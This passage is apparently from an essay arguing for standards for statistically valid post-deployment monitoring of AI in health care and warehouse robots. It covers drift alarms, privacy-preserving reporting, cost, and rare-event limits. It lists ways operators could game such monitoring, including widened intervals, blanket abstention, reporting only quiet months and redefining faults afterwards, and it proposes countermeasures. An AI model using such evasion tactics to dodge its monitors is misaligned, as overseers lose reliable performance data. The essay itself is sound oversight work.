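In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) offer a test that, like the earlier alarm for harmful shifts, checks whether a model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ. Here too, a standard can fix the form of the test and the permitted rate of false alarms, and doctors or engineers can set τ. They also point out a trade-off among false alarms, detection delay, the number of labels and the level of detail for subgroups. A standard can't remove this trade-off, but it can require operators to publish the balance they chose.

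Operators may also refuse to share their data, and companies may have promised their customers not to share activity logs. Operators could instead publish only counts, times and averages, as in weather forecasting. Small groups would need protection, since a table row that covers only one child could identify that child. An independent auditor could make the figures more trustworthy by choosing the random cases and checking some of the labels on site.

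Developers may also tune their models to a published test, but this is less of a risk with live evaluation than with a fixed test set, because nobody can train on data that have not been collected yet. Operators could still cheat by widening every interval or abstaining on every difficult case, but measuring sharpness and the abstention rate would reveal both. They could also report only a quiet month or redefine a fault afterwards, so the standard would have to make them register the dates, definitions and limits before the data arrive.

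Cost may be a bigger obstacle than cheating. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after installation. A small clinic might not be able to afford daily audits. It could start with the log and a small random sample, and report wide error bars rather than skip the measurement.

Rare events are the hardest problem for any such standard. Safety functions for robots that work beside people commonly have to keep dangerous failures below one per million hours, according to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026). To show this from live use with 95% confidence, the warehouse would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Its 40 robots would take more than eight years to accumulate those hours, and by then the detector would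 probably have changed many times.

Common definitions would let operators with the same detector combine their records and count warning signs that are more frequent than injuries, such as confident misses. To estimate the risk of injury, they would still have to know how often a miss leads to one, which depends on the building, the robots' speed and the people in the aisles. For rare dangers, live evaluation can therefore only supplement conventional safety engineering. The warehouse would still need the laser scanner, and the warehouse's records would show how often the scanner had to stop a robot after the detector's output was "clear".
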